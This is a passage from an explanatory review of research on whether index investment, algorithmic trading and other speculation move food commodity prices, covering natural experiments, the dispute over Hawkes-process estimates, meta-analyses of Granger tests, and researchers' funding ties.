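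Janzen and colleagues relied on the same link with oil to estimate the effect of index trading on peak wheat prices at 1%. The link may also have weakened since then. Basu and Bautheac (2025), in *Financialization of commodity markets*, suggest that the 2008 crisis and the monetary policy that followed started a return to the older pattern. If index funds stayed invested during those years, their presence alone cannot explain the earlier rise in correlations.

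### Notes that oblige a bank to buy

An investor who buys a commodity-linked note lends money to a bank and is repaid according to the later price of a commodity such as oil, gold or corn. The bank hedges this obligation by buying futures on the pricing date, the day it sets the note's terms, so these purchases aren't based on new information about the commodity.

Henderson, Pearson and Wang (2015), in *New Evidence on the Financialization of Commodity Markets*, used these notes to test whether purchases not prompted by news move prices. On about 350 pricing dates, the futures price rose by an average of 0.29%, which would be 1.7 cents on a $6 bushel of wheat. Prices fell by an average of 0.42% on the 42 days when the final payment was set and the bank no longer needed its futures.

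Ready and Ready (2021), in *Order Flows and Financial Investor Impacts in Commodity Futures Markets*, repeated the work and found almost the same rise, 28 basis points. But they calculated that the bank's purchase averaged only $11 million, which should move the price by less than 6 basis points. In the easiest markets to trade in, where banks issued about 90% of the notes, the rise was 24 basis points and the expected effect was 2.6.

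How banks chose the date seems to explain the rise. For about half the notes, the bank had already filed a document naming the pricing date, and prices did not rise on those dates on average. The whole rise came from the other notes, whose dates the bank could probably choose. Investors may be more willing to buy a note linked to oil on a day when oil is going up. In that case the rising price led to the note and was not caused by the purchase of futures.

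Banks set the final payment date when they issue the note, so they cannot choose it to suit the market, which makes the price fall on those dates potentially better evidence. But Ready and Ready found that prices fell by an average of only 10 basis points on 54 dates, which is small enough to be due to chance. After seeing this result, Henderson and colleagues rechecked their list and found they had wrongly included 10 notes and left out 24. Their corrected list gave a fall of 15 basis points on the day, also consistent with chance, and 51 over two days, which was of borderline statistical significance. Ready and Ready doubt that a bank would wait until the next day to sell.

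They did find unusual buying in the five minutes before pricing, and a price rise about as large as that buying should cause. The notes are therefore evidence of a brief price effect of a few basis points, mostly in oil and metals.

### Index orders at the end of the day

Funds that track an index try to trade near the daily settlement, when the exchange sets the official closing price, because the index uses that price. Ready and Ready used this timing to look for the effect of index orders in 13 agricultural markets from 2008 to 2020. They focused on the last minutes of trading, which excluded most of the day's other news.

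In weeks when index traders bought, prices rose just before the settlement. The rise over the whole week was 46% of what ordinary orders of the same size would cause near the settlement. About 40% of the weekly rise came in the last half hour of each day, and nearly a third in the last five minutes.

Based on Ready and Ready's figures, a typical week's index buying or selling would move the price by about 0.4% over the whole week and by about 0.17% in those last half hours. The smaller number is more reliable. Hedge funds and similar speculators often buy in the same weeks as index traders, and when Ready and Ready allowed for this, the whole-week effect shrank sharply while the effect near the settlement hardly changed.

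For wheat at $6 a bushel, 0.17% is one cent. Prices began to fall back within minutes of the settlement, and by the end of the following week they had lost all of the last half hour's rise. This brief effect helps explain the small negative next-day effects that Aulerich and colleagues mostly found.

Yearly changes in index weights give a similar result. According to Ready and Ready, a 2021 study by Yan, Irwin and Sanders found that prices moved modestly when the S&P-GSCI changed its weights and then appeared to move back, though the reversal could have been chance.

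### The monthly roll

The monthly roll is another case of buying and selling that is not prompted by news, because it takes place on published dates, the fifth to ninth business days of the month, regardless of the harvest. Its weakness as an experiment is that traders know about it in advance.

Mou (2011), in *Limits to Arbitrage and Commodity Index Investment*, tested two strategies that profit from the roll by trading ahead of the funds. From January 2000 to March 2010, the strategies had Sharpe ratios of up to 4.4. This ratio divides the return above that of a safe investment by its volatility, and most fund managers would be satisfied with 1. The roll's effect on prices lost index investors an average of 3.6% a year, or $18 million on a $500 million investment.

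The strategies earned more when index funds were large relative to the futures market and less when more traders competed for the profit. One would expect both patterns if the roll caused the price movement.

The effect varied between foods. According to Aulerich and colleagues, Mou found that the spread between delivery months widened greatly in livestock but only modestly in grains. They also cite a study in which spreads for corn, soybeans and wheat widened during the roll and soon returned to normal. Their own daily data, from 2004 to 2009, show no widening. The years covered may explain the difference, since Ready and Ready cite evidence from Mou and a later study that the predictable profits had disappeared by 2007.

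So the roll did briefly change the difference between two futures prices, at the pension funds' expense. The profits from this had disappeared before the food price spike of 2008.

### Bans on futures trading

Governments have sometimes removed futures traders from a market. The US Congress banned trading in onion futures in 1958, after critics blamed speculators for wild prices, and the ban is still in force. A chart by the economist Roger Gray, which the business school EDHEC reproduces, shows that onion prices varied less within each season while futures traders were active than before that period or after the ban.

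Lawmakers tend to impose bans after prices have been volatile, and prices often settle afterwards anyway. That would make a ban look successful even if it did nothing, so higher volatility after the onion ban is harder to dismiss. But Gray published in 1963 and had at most five seasons to study after the ban, so one bad harvest could affect the result.

Onion prices have not been stable without futures. According to figures quoted in Time, they rose 400% from October 2006 to April 2007, fell 96% by March 2008 and then rebounded 300% in about a month. Onions that started at $1.00 would have gone to $5.00, then 20 cents, then 80 cents. Bad weather caused the first rise and overproduction caused the crash. But onions cannot be stored for years like wheat, so their prices would probably swing more than wheat prices with or without futures. The Time columnist also doubted that the onion story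 proves futures trading calms prices.

Germany banned grain futures in the 1890s. According to Future of Capitalism's *Lincoln Lenin and Speculators* (2009), Jacks studied this ban and the ban on onion futures in *Populists v. Theorists* and concluded that futures markets are generally associated with lower price volatility. In *Financialization in Commodity Markets* (2019), Chari and Christiano compared a large group of commodities with and without futures markets and found no support for the claim that more futures trading raises the level and volatility of spot prices.

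A ban removes hedgers as well as speculators, and the two historical bans came long before index funds existed. The evidence counts against banning futures trading to stabilize prices, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if a regulator removed only index funds, or in judging whether those funds make food more expensive.

### The invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a different kind of natural experiment, because it changed the outlook for grain supplies as well as the trading. Carter and Steinbach (2023), in *Did Grain Futures Prices Overreact to the Russia-Ukraine War?*, used it to look for herding, in which traders copy one another instead of judging the news. They compared actual prices with estimates of what prices would have been without the war. Wheat was 30% higher than estimated immediately after the invasion, and corn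 was 10% higher.

The later journal version reports 35% for wheat and 16% for corn, measured until the European Union announced new export routes for Ukrainian grain. Carter and Steinbach found that their control commodities did not respond to the war, and they found no sign of unusual pressure from speculators. They conclude that the market fairly priced the risk to Black Sea grain shipments.

The results are good evidence against a general rush into commodities, which should have raised the control prices too. They are weaker evidence that wheat traders did not overreact. Traders chasing news of the war would also have bought more wheat than corn, so overreaction could explain the larger rise in wheat too. The absence of unusual speculative pressure is more relevant, though it depends on how well position reports capture what traders did in a few hectic weeks.

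Other researchers read the episode differently. The Chicago Fed's *Why the Russian Invasion of Ukraine Moved Wheat Futures Prices More* (2024) points out that US wheat futures rose more than European ones, although Europe is closer to the war. It attributes this to easier access to the US market, which let speculators amplify some of the price movements. This again compares linked markets that differ in more than one way.

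Sato's *The Role of Financial Traders for Price Responses to Shocks* examines 13 agricultural markets and finds that financial traders reduced price movements during the war but increased them during the global financial crisis. The calming effect weakened and eventually reversed as their share of the market grew. If so, whether a class of traders causes harm can depend on its share of the market, and evidence from one crisis may not apply to another.

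### From moving a price to causing a spike

These studies are good evidence that index traders can move prices. To blame the traders for a particular spike, a researcher also needs to know how much they bought and when, and how long the effect on prices lasted.

How much index traders raised the price of Chicago wheat depends heavily on whether the effect of their orders lasted and how much of their buying it applied to. Index traders added about 170,000 contracts between 2003 and 2006, worth about $3 billion at $3.50 a bushel. Ready and Ready estimate that an average order in wheat moves the price by 1.55 basis points per million dollars. If that effect had been permanent and had applied to all $3 billion, index traders would have raised the price by about 46%.

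But orders near the settlement move prices only half to two-thirds as much as orders over the whole day, and index traders' purchases moved prices only 46% as much as other orders near the settlement. With both corrections, the rise would be 11% to 14%. If prices fell back within a week or so, as they did after the settlement, almost nothing would remain by 2008. The starting figure is itself rough, because the estimates come from later years, when trading conditions were different.

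All these figures have a timing problem. Index traders had built up most of their wheat position by mid-2006, so even a permanent 46% effect would have come too early to explain the rise to the 2008 peak, although it could have raised the starting price.

A slow effect could still exist. Studies that cover minutes or days can separate index buying from other causes because little else happens in that time. Over two or three years there are several harvests, a change in energy prices and perhaps a recession, so index buying can no longer be separated from these other causes.

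## Algorithmic trading: what order-by-order records show

Critics blame algorithmic traders for sudden price swings rather than for years of high food prices. Harvests rarely change within minutes, and exchanges record every order, so any brief effect of their trading should be easier to isolate than the slow effect of index buying. But most researchers see the orders without learning who sent them.

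### What trading programs do

A market-making program offers to buy and to sell at the same time. It might offer to buy wheat at $6.00 a bushel and sell it at $6.00¼, which earns $12.50 on a 5,000-bushel contract if other traders accept both offers. It loses money if the price falls before it can sell what it has bought, so it changes or cancels its orders within a fraction of a second when the market moves. These programs usually make trading cheaper, but if many of them cancel at once, a farmer who needs to sell may find few buyers.

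Some programs follow trends. Statistical arbitrage programs trade on a usual relationship between prices, for example by buying corn when shares rise. Execution programs split a large order into small ones. A fund that wants 500 wheat contracts might use an execution program to buy ten a minute for 50 minutes, so that it does not use up all the best offers at once.

### How much of the trading is automated

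Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, used transaction records from CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchanges, to separate orders sent by software from orders people entered by hand. Both worked for the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The table gives software's share of trading volume for two two-year periods, each ending in October. The last column gives the share of volume in which two programs traded with each other.

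| Market | Automated, 2014–2016 | Automated, 2016–2018 | Both sides automated, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 53.1% | 62.2% | 39.2% |
| Live cattle | 46.1% | 60.4% | 37.0% |
| Soybeans | 47.9% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Corn | 45.7% | 52.5% | 29.0% |
| Crude oil | 60.4% | 69.4% | 49.9% |
| S&P 500 share index | 70.3% | 72.9% | 55.3% |

Across all agricultural futures, the share rose from 48.5% to 55.5%. It is probably higher today, since it had been rising for years by 2018.

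These figures count every order that software sends, including a grain elevator's hedge split up by an execution program, so they do not mean that high-frequency traders did 62% of the trading in wheat. Trading was also slower in crop futures than in share futures. In corn, about two-thirds of the standing offers that other traders accepted had waited more than a minute, compared with less than a quarter in S&P 500 futures. People still handled much of the trading in spreads, which traders use to roll their positions. Software sent about 65% of corn orders when both sides were trading a single delivery month, but only 46% when both were trading a spread.

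The large trader data that helped researchers study index funds omit many of the fastest traders. Traders who hold no position at the end of the day do not have to report to the CFTC, as Bicchetti and Maystre (2012) point out in *The Synchronized and Long-Lasting Structural Change on Commodity Markets*. Large automated traders often closed a position within a minute of opening it, according to Haynes and Roberts.

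### The Flash Crash

The best-known accusation against trading algorithms concerns US shares rather than food. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 9% within five minutes, then recovered part of the loss over the next 20. If wheat fell by the same percentage from $6 a bushel, a farmer who sold one contract at the bottom would lose $2,700.

Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, published a joint report that September. In Bicchetti and Maystre's summary of it, a mutual fund's selling started the sharp fall in prices, and high-frequency traders accelerated the effect of that selling and added to the fall.

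The share of the fall attributable to the fast traders depends on what their actual trading is compared with. The fund's selling would probably have lowered the price by less if the fast traders had kept their offers open. But if they had not been in the market at all, the fund might have found fewer buyers and the price might have fallen further. The records show who sold to whom and in what order, but investigators have to estimate what the other traders would have done in either case.

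Even complete records may also fail to distinguish a program that sold because of the fall from one whose ordinary trading happened to coincide with it. A market-making program that bought from the fund and sold a second later may have been limiting its own risk, as it does on any other day. A trend-following program may have sold at the same moment because the price was falling. The two sales look alike in the order book, and both push the price down.

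Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, looked for warning signs of crashes rather than for who caused them. Using ten-minute windows, they estimated how much price changes were triggering further price changes, and concluded that this measure could detect the approach of the Flash Crash. The measure stayed constant in another crash, which they took as a sign of an outside cause. Two crashes are too few to show how often the measure would give a false alarm.

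Commodity markets have had similar episodes. On 5 May 2011 the price of oil plunged within minutes and fell $13 that day, with no major news to explain it. Bicchetti and Maystre cite press reports that linked this and other accidents to high-frequency funds, but press reports are much weaker evidence than an official investigation.

### Price changes that set off more price changes

Filimonov and Sornette's method comes from the study of earthquakes, which set off aftershocks. It uses a Hawkes process, a model in which every event makes further events more likely for a while:

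rate of price changes at time *t* = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *tᵢ*)

μ is the rate at which outside news changes the price. Each earlier price change, at time *tᵢ*, adds an amount φ that fades as time passes. Adding up φ over all later times gives *n*, the average number of further changes that one price change directly sets off. If *n* is below 1, the average rate is μ ÷ (1 − *n*), which makes *n* also the share of price changes that the market generates itself. For example, if news causes 30 price changes an hour and *n* is 0.7, there will be 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 changes an hour, of which 70 are self-generated.

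In S&P 500 futures, Filimonov and Sornette estimated that the share of price changes due to outside information fell from 70% in 1998 to less than 30% after 2007. They attributed the decline to the growth of algorithmic trading.

Filimonov, Bicchetti and colleagues applied the method to wheat, corn, soybeans, sugar and oil in *Quantification of the high level of endogeneity and of structural regime shifts* (2013). They concluded that at least 60–70% of price changes were self-generated, up from 20–30% earlier. The United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) published the study, and campaigners soon used it. The US-based Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP, 2013) quoted the 60–70% figure to the CFTC, which had already cited the study in a consultation on automated trading.

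The earlier figure is less well supported. Filimonov and colleagues could not calculate the share for commodities before electronic trading became common in about 2005, so they assumed that it had been no higher than in stock futures. They had early data for one food market, European white sugar, where the share rose from about 30% to 55% during 2007.

The measure also counts price changes regardless of their size or direction. If the price of corn moves up and down by a quarter of a cent 70 times in an hour, those changes can all be self-generated and leave the price where it started. Self-generated changes can also be justified. When a crop report comes out, traders may need several minutes and dozens of trades to agree on a new price, and the model may attribute only the first few changes to the report.

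In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), of the investment firm Capital Fund Management, disputed that the share had risen at all. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that the influence of a price change fades quickly, and had fitted the model to short windows. Hardiman and colleagues found that the influence fades slowly, so that some of the reaction comes hours or days later. When they allowed for this, *n* stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011.

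Suppose each price change always sets off one more on average. If half of these reactions came within 30 minutes in 1998 and 80% did in 2010, a researcher using 30-minute windows would see the self-generated share rise from about 50% to about 80%, even though only the speed of the reactions had changed. Hardiman and colleagues checked this by creating artificial data in which *n* was always 1 and reactions became faster over time. Filimonov and Sornette's method produced a rising trend from these data, much like the one they had published. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, found that the rise disappears from the real data if the window shrinks as trading speeds up.

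An *n* of 1 is also problematic because it would mean that outside news causes almost none of the price changes. Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that slow shifts in the general level of activity can produce this estimate. If a busy morning follows a quiet night, the morning's price changes come close together, and fitting a model that ignores the shift makes it look as if they set each other off. They doubt that anyone can reliably measure such long-lasting influence from high-frequency data.

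Both groups accept that markets now react faster over short periods. They disagree about whether trading sets off more price changes in total, as a critic of algorithmic trading would need to show. Later work on food does not settle the disagreement. *Price Discovery and Market Reflexivity in Agricultural Futures Contracts with Different Maturities* (Volkenand, Filler and Odening, 2020) estimated that 50–70% of trading activity in agricultural futures was self-generated, but the share could also have been high before algorithms arrived.

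In December 2015, the CFTC proposed controls on automated trading that covered trading firms, brokers and exchanges. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 (CFTC, *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020).

### Crop prices that move with shares

Bicchetti and Maystre, who worked for UNCTAD, looked for signs of algorithmic trading in how closely commodity futures and S&P 500 futures moved together. They measured the correlation between the two over intervals of an hour, five minutes, ten seconds and one second. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means the two move in step.

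For oil, the correlation over ten seconds averaged 0.04 between January 2007 and March 2008. It rose to 0.20 in October 2008, after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and reached 0.47 in September 2011. Bicchetti and Maystre argue that oil supply and the health of the economy do not change every few seconds, and that human investors cannot react that quickly. They conclude that high-frequency programs, especially trend-following ones, play a key role.

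The evidence is weaker for food than for oil. Prices of wheat, corn, soybeans, sugar and live cattle also began to move with shares in September and October 2008, but less strongly than oil, and the pattern is clear only when price changes are measured over five minutes or longer. Over ten seconds it appears faintly in corn, soybeans and wheat. Over one second there is no clear change, partly because trades were too infrequent. Corn was the most actively traded of the five, yet in December 2009 it had only two 15-second stretches with a trade in every second.

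A link over a few seconds shows that computers were trading, but they may have been reacting to the same news. If weak US employment figures lower expected demand for both oil and shares, programs in both markets may sell within a second. Human traders might have taken ten minutes to do the same, so the correlation would have appeared only over longer intervals. The timing also suggests that algorithms were not the whole cause. Electronic trading spread through commodity markets from 2005, but the link appeared only with the financial crisis, when news about the world economy affected nearly every market. Bicchetti and Maystre attribute the change to new technology, more active investing and lasting uncertainty.

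Tang and Xiong had attributed the closer link between commodities to index investors. Bicchetti and Maystre pointed to a different class, noting that index funds' share of commodity investment fell from 65–85% in 2005–2007 to about 35% in October 2011. Neither study matched the correlations to the trades of the class it blamed, and both classes may have contributed.

### The dispute over cattle prices

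US live cattle futures were unusually volatile in 2015. Among producers' groups, the National Cattlemen's Beef Association blamed high-frequency traders, while R-CALF USA blamed the largest meat packers, according to Perishable News' *Fast Traders, Meat Packers Scrutinized For US Cattle Market Swings* (2016). The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, agreed to review cattle pricing, including the effect of high-frequency trading, according to AgNet West's *Federal Review of Cattle Markets to Last Months*.

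The Association asked CME Group to limit the number of order messages and to impose a one-second delay between a trader's actions. The Cattle Site's *Market Volatility Continues to Concern Cattle Producers* (2016) reports that it also wanted the exchange to release audit trail data and do more against "spoofing", which means placing orders and withdrawing them within moments to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Iowa Farm Bureau's *NCBA working to address market volatility* (2016) reports that a Chicago jury convicted a trader of spoofing in November 2015, in the first criminal case of its kind. The cattle producers, though, were complaining about fast traders in general.

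Starting in February 2016, CME Group capped the number of order updates that livestock traders could send for each trade they made, according to Meat+Poultry's *CME aims to curb volatility in cattle markets* (2016). It later also shortened trading hours, but the National Cattlemen's Beef Association said the changes did not address the problem, according to Drovers' *NCBA*.

The producers had some reason for suspicion. Automated trading grew from about 32% of livestock futures trading in 2012–2014 to 46% in the next two years and nearly 60% in the two after that. But automation and volatility could have risen for separate reasons, so economists looked for the kind of price movement that fast trading should produce.

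Couleau, Serra and Garcia (2017), in *The Effects of Microstructure Noise on Realized Volatility*, split the price of cattle into two parts:

observed price = efficient price × noise

The efficient price reflects what traders know about supply and demand. Noise is any brief departure from it. For example, when trades alternate between a market maker's buying and selling prices, the recorded price moves back and forth even though traders have learned nothing new about the supply of cattle or the demand for them.

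To measure the noise, they squared the price changes over a day and added them up, using first short intervals and then longer ones. In the simplest case, where the noise at one moment is unrelated to the noise at the next,

measured variance = variance of efficient price + 2 × number of intervals × variance of noise

A day has 240 times as many one-second intervals as four-minute intervals, so noise adds 240 times as much to the total when the researcher measures every second. The efficient price contributes the same amount either way, so the difference between the two totals shows how much noise there is. Couleau and colleagues used a more general version of this method that allows noise to persist and to depend on the efficient price.

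They found that noise inflated measured volatility over short intervals but disappeared at three to four minutes. The noise averaged about one cent a pound between 2011 and 2015, or 0.6% to 0.9% of the price. That is $400 on a 40,000-pound contract, enough for a rancher who trades at a bad moment to notice, though the error can also favour the rancher. Volatility in 2015 remained high after they removed the noise, and they attributed that volatility mainly to supply and demand.

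A later version, *Microstructure Noise and Realized Variance in the Live Cattle Futures Market* (2019), added data for 2016 and found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused economically meaningful noise. It also found that the measures taken by the exchange and the producers had not reduced the noise. If heavy order messaging had been the main source, the cap should have helped, unless it was too loose to change what traders did.

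The studies are good evidence against the complaint that rapid quoting made cattle prices flicker enough to explain the volatility of 2015. They are weak evidence against the complaint that automated trading moved prices over longer periods, because the method separates noise from the efficient price only by how long a movement lasts. If trend-following programs had pushed cattle prices down for three days, Couleau and colleagues would have counted the whole fall as a change in the efficient price. Their data also did not identify high-frequency traders, so they could not tell how much of the noise came from those traders rather than from sparse trading or from rounding prices to the nearest permitted step.

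Couleau and colleagues report a similar result from Wang, who studied rapid quoting in the corn market between 2008 and 2013. The extra volatility was greatest over a quarter of a second. It was between 3% and 10% of the smallest permitted price step, or at most $1.25 per contract, and it shrank over those years.

### From minutes to months

High-frequency traders are unlikely to keep food prices high for months. A fast program that buys 10,000 wheat contracts in a month usually sells about as many, so it adds almost nothing to demand over the month. It could raise the average price only if its purchases pushed the price up more than its sales pushed it down, or if other traders mistook its purchases for information, bought contracts themselves and kept them.

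The growth of electronic trading overlapped with the price spike of 2007 and 2008. Bicchetti and Maystre counted about 307,000 trades in Chicago wheat futures in 2006 and 2.1 million in 2008. But there were still 1.8 million in 2009, after food prices had fallen, so heavy electronic trading was not enough to keep prices high. The number of trades is only a rough guide to algorithmic activity, because an execution program can split one large order into hundreds of small ones.

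Filimonov and colleagues looked for a connection between short-term trading and the longer price cycle. In oil, the self-generated share of price changes grew as the price rose towards its peak in July 2008, and it stayed high while the price collapsed. In wheat and corn, it dipped slightly in early 2008, when wheat prices were peaking. They acknowledge that a measure based on ten-minute windows is not designed to explain bubbles that last months. They suggest that where the measure rose during a bubble, herding among investors over months spread to the programs that trade within minutes. If so, the programs' unusual activity was a result of the bubble rather than its cause.

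Slower programs could still affect food prices. A trend-following fund may use software to choose its trades and then hold wheat for weeks, which is long enough to produce the kind of spike that Lagi and colleagues modelled. A study of ten-minute windows would miss the fund's effect, and a study of noise would count it as a change in the efficient price. Testing for this effect would require week-to-week data on what such funds held.

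## What reviews of the whole literature conclude

By 2015 there were well over a hundred studies of speculation and commodity prices, and several research teams had started to review them. Two of the main reviews counted how many studies found harm, and a third pooled the statistical results of 54 studies. None of the three concluded that speculation had a large general effect on prices. But the pooled analysis did not establish whether speculation has no effect or the usual test is too weak to find one.

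### Counting studies

*Is financial speculation with agricultural commodities harmful or helpful?* (Will, Prehn and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 35 studies of farm commodities published between 2010 and 2012. Ten were peer-reviewed journal articles, and the other 25 were "grey literature", meaning research published outside journals, such as working papers. Not every study addressed every question, so the totals in the table differ.

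| Finding | Journal articles | Grey literature |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that speculation affects price levels | 8 of 8 | 10 of 19 |
| No evidence of lasting harm to price stability | 4 of 4 | 9 of 13 |
| Warns against regulation or sees benefits in index trading | 7 of 7 | 8 of 13 |

These counts come from a digest that Geoff Gilbert (2016) wrote for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. He is not the Gilbert who studied index positions and food prices. He objects that Will and colleagues wrote of a "vast majority" when the count was 10 of 19. Adding the journal articles makes it 18 of 27, or two-thirds. Will and the same three colleagues nevertheless called the concern about speculation a "false alarm" in a policy brief (published as Glauben, Pies and colleagues, 2012).

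The journal articles are also less independent of one another than they appear in the table. CAIA points out that Irwin or his frequent co-author Dwight Sanders helped to write six of the ten. Will and colleagues recognised this problem and used the grey literature as a check, but its results on price levels were almost evenly split.

Haase, Seiler Zimmermann and Zimmermann (2016), in *The impact of speculation on commodity futures markets*, reviewed 100 studies covering all kinds of commodities. About as many supported the accusations against speculators as contradicted them. Studies that measured speculation directly, using data on what speculators held or traded, were more favourable to speculators, except in studies of price. Indirect measures infer speculation from something else, as Lagi and colleagues did from price movements. Applying stricter quality standards made little difference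 to the balance of findings.

Earlier summaries of the same project gave a more favourable picture of speculation. According to a Swiss federal government presentation, the team found no effect or a calming one in 79% of the studies. The team's own announcement, Hochschule Luzern's *Auswirkungen von Finanzspekulation auf Preisausschläge von Rohstoffen untersucht* (2015), reported that 47% of the studies found that speculation reduced price swings, 37% found no effect and 16% found that it increased them. Within a year, the ratio of favourable to unfavourable findings went from about three to one to roughly even, perhaps because the team selected or sorted the studies differently. Sorting involves judgement, since a study can have mixed results. Aulerich and colleagues, for example, found a negative effect in 3 of 12 markets and none in the other 9, which a reviewer could reasonably classify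 as either a negative effect or no effect.

A more basic weakness of counting studies is that a study too small to detect an effect counts as evidence against it. A daily test of about 1,100 observations would detect an effect of 6 basis points only about one time in six. If the effect was real and 30 independent teams ran such a test, about 25 would fail to detect it, and a reviewer would report a five-to-one majority against it.

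### Pooling 2,106 test results

In *The Impact of Speculation on Commodity Prices*, Wimmer, Geyer-Klingeberg and colleagues (2020) tried to improve on counting by collecting 2,106 p-values from Granger tests and analysing them together.

If speculation never predicted prices and every test was sound, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 105 of the 2,106 would fall below 0.05 by chance. But finding more than 105 would not prove an effect, because researchers tend to report the tests that gave statistically significant results.

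A real effect should also produce smaller p-values in larger samples. With 1,147 days of data, a push of 6 basis points is about as large as its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.3. With four times as many days, the standard error halves and the p-value falls to about 0.04. If there is no effect, more data will not systematically lower the p-value. A simple version of a pooled analysis looks for this pattern with the equation

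*z*ᵢ = α + β√*n*ᵢ + (adjustments for how study *i* was designed) + error

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of observations in test *i*, and *z*ᵢ is the p-value converted to a scale where higher values mean stronger evidence. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.05 becomes 1.64 and 0.01 becomes 2.33. If β is above zero, the evidence gets stronger as samples grow, as it should when an effect is real.

The adjustments matter because the tests differed so much. Wimmer and colleagues accounted for 23 differences in design. Most of the disagreement between studies came from differences in which commodities and years they covered, whether they tried to predict returns, volatility or spreads, and which other causes they included.

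Wimmer and colleagues then used their equation to predict the result of a test with the best design. The predicted result was not statistically significant for that design or for several variations on it. Which design is best is partly a matter of opinion, but since the variations led to the same conclusion, it is less likely to be the product of one questionable choice.

Reviews that pool Granger tests conclude that either speculation has no genuine overall effect in agricultural, energy and metal markets, or the test is not powerful enough to detect it. Pooling cannot show which is true, because it reduces the influence of chance but does not remove a weakness that all the tests share. If prices respond to speculation on the same day, tests that look for effects on later days can miss the response, even if 2,000 of them are pooled.

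A p-value also does not show the direction of an effect, so a test in which prices fall after speculators buy can be as statistically significant as one in which they rise. Speculation could still affect prices in particular markets even if it has no overall effect, especially as the results varied by commodity.

Economists still use the test. Staugaitis (2022), in *Speculation Impact on Agricultural and Other Commodity Price Movements*, applied it to data from 1986 to 2021 with lags of one to two weeks, and found that returns mostly predicted speculation, not the other way round.

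### Why better journals report less harm

Even after accounting for the 23 differences, Wimmer and colleagues also found that studies in higher-ranked journals reported significantly less evidence that speculation drives prices. Will and colleagues' counts show a similar divide between journal articles and grey literature. This is surprising, because journals usually prefer papers that find an effect.

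Better methods are one possible explanation. In *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*, Bruns and Stern used simulated data to show how false positives arise. In small samples, the usual formulas for choosing how many past periods to include tend to pick too many, which makes a link appear where there is none. Researchers can also try several versions of a test and publish the one that "worked", a practice known as p-hacking. Referees at good journals may catch more of these errors, including some that a list of 23 features would not cover.

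Referees may also share a belief that markets are efficient and question a paper harder if it finds otherwise. The pattern may instead arise because a few productive authors with similar methods can write much of a journal literature. The ranking result is consistent with all three explanations. A fair test would give referees the same paper with its findings reversed and check whether they judged the methods differently.

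### The null hypothesis as a burden of proof

Geoff Gilbert mainly criticizes Will and colleagues for examining studies that found harm more critically than studies that found none. Will and colleagues argued that because the studies started from the null hypothesis that speculation does no harm, researchers who rejected it were making the positive claim and had to justify their data and methods.

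A study can fail to find harm because its methods are poor. Suppose ten studies find harm, ten do not, and four in each group have serious flaws. A reviewer who checks all 20 and discards the flawed ones is left with six on each side. A reviewer who checks only the studies that find harm is left with six that find it and ten that do not, although the evidence is evenly balanced.

Within a single study, the choice of null hypothesis similarly determines which side wins when the evidence is weak. Suppose a researcher estimates that index traders raised the price of wheat by 4%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6% to 14%, so the researcher cannot reject either the hypothesis that index traders had no effect or the hypothesis that they raised the price by 10%.

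The choice of starting point matters less with better data. If the standard error were 1 point, the range would be about 2% to 6%, and the researcher could reject both starting points. Readers can't see this difference if a study reports only "no significant effect", but the range shows them which effects the data rule out.

Nearly all the research on food prices starts from the assumption that speculation has no effect, which puts the burden of proof on those who say it does. Campaigners have objected to applying that standard to policy. Braunschweig (2015), writing for the Swiss campaign group Erklärung von Bern, argues in *Keine fahrlässige Spekulation mit Nahrungsmitteln* that governments should apply the precautionary principle rather than wait for final scientific proof. Chilton (2012), a commissioner of the US futures regulator, complained in *Be Careful What You Ask For, You Might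 Just Get It* that Wall Street wanted the regulator to rebut studies that often relied on the Granger test.

### Who pays for the research

Both sides of the debate have had money or a cause at stake. The best-known report on the academics' interests is The New York Times' *Academics’ favorable views bolstered by commodity industry’s money* (2013). It was about Irwin and Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston who had told Congress and federal agencies that speculators were not to blame for high prices.

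Pirrong's disclosure forms listed paid outside work involving 11 clients since 2011. He had worked for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the commodity trader Trafigura and a financial industry association that was suing to block limits on speculation. The newspaper found that he had left such ties out of most of his public statements on the subject. Irwin was a consultant to a business that serves hedge funds and investment banks, and the exchange's publicity staff had helped him pitch opinion articles to newspapers. The exchange had also given his university more than $1.4 million since 2008, though none of it went to the school where he teaches.

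Both men said that money had not influenced their work. The economist James Hamilton defended them in Econbrowser's *A lack of ethics*, calling the article a personal attack that ignored the substance of the research. He quoted Pirrong as saying that most of his consulting and testimony had been against Wall Street and commodity trading firms, and that no firm with a stake in the issue had funded his research on speculation.

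The reported ties are a good reason for disclosure, but they do not show that the findings are wrong. Replication is a better check, and other researchers often get the same results from the weekly public data. Gilbert, who blamed index investment in 2010, later found that his evidence weakened when he added more years, which is hard to attribute to a wish to protect speculators. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the regulator's confidential daily records, so readers have to trust the researchers more for those results.

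Haase and colleagues' project also had industry partners, along with Swiss federal innovation funding. Hochschule Luzern's project description, *Impact von Finanzinvestments auf die Rohstoffpreise*, calls commodity investments attractive and lists guidelines for building indexes among the project's goals. The team therefore had some reason to hope that index products were harmless, although its 2016 article was less favourable to speculators than its earlier announcement.

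On the other side, Masters ran a hedge fund when he testified and later set up Better Markets. A fund manager can gain or lose from new rules on commodity trading, depending on what the fund holds. Better Markets produced its own literature review. Its president, Kelleher (2012), cited the review in a reply to Pirrong and said the group had attached it to a letter to the regulator about position limits. An organisation arguing for limits has as much reason to favour studies that find harm as an exchange has to promote studies that find none.

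### Price levels, volatility and co-movement

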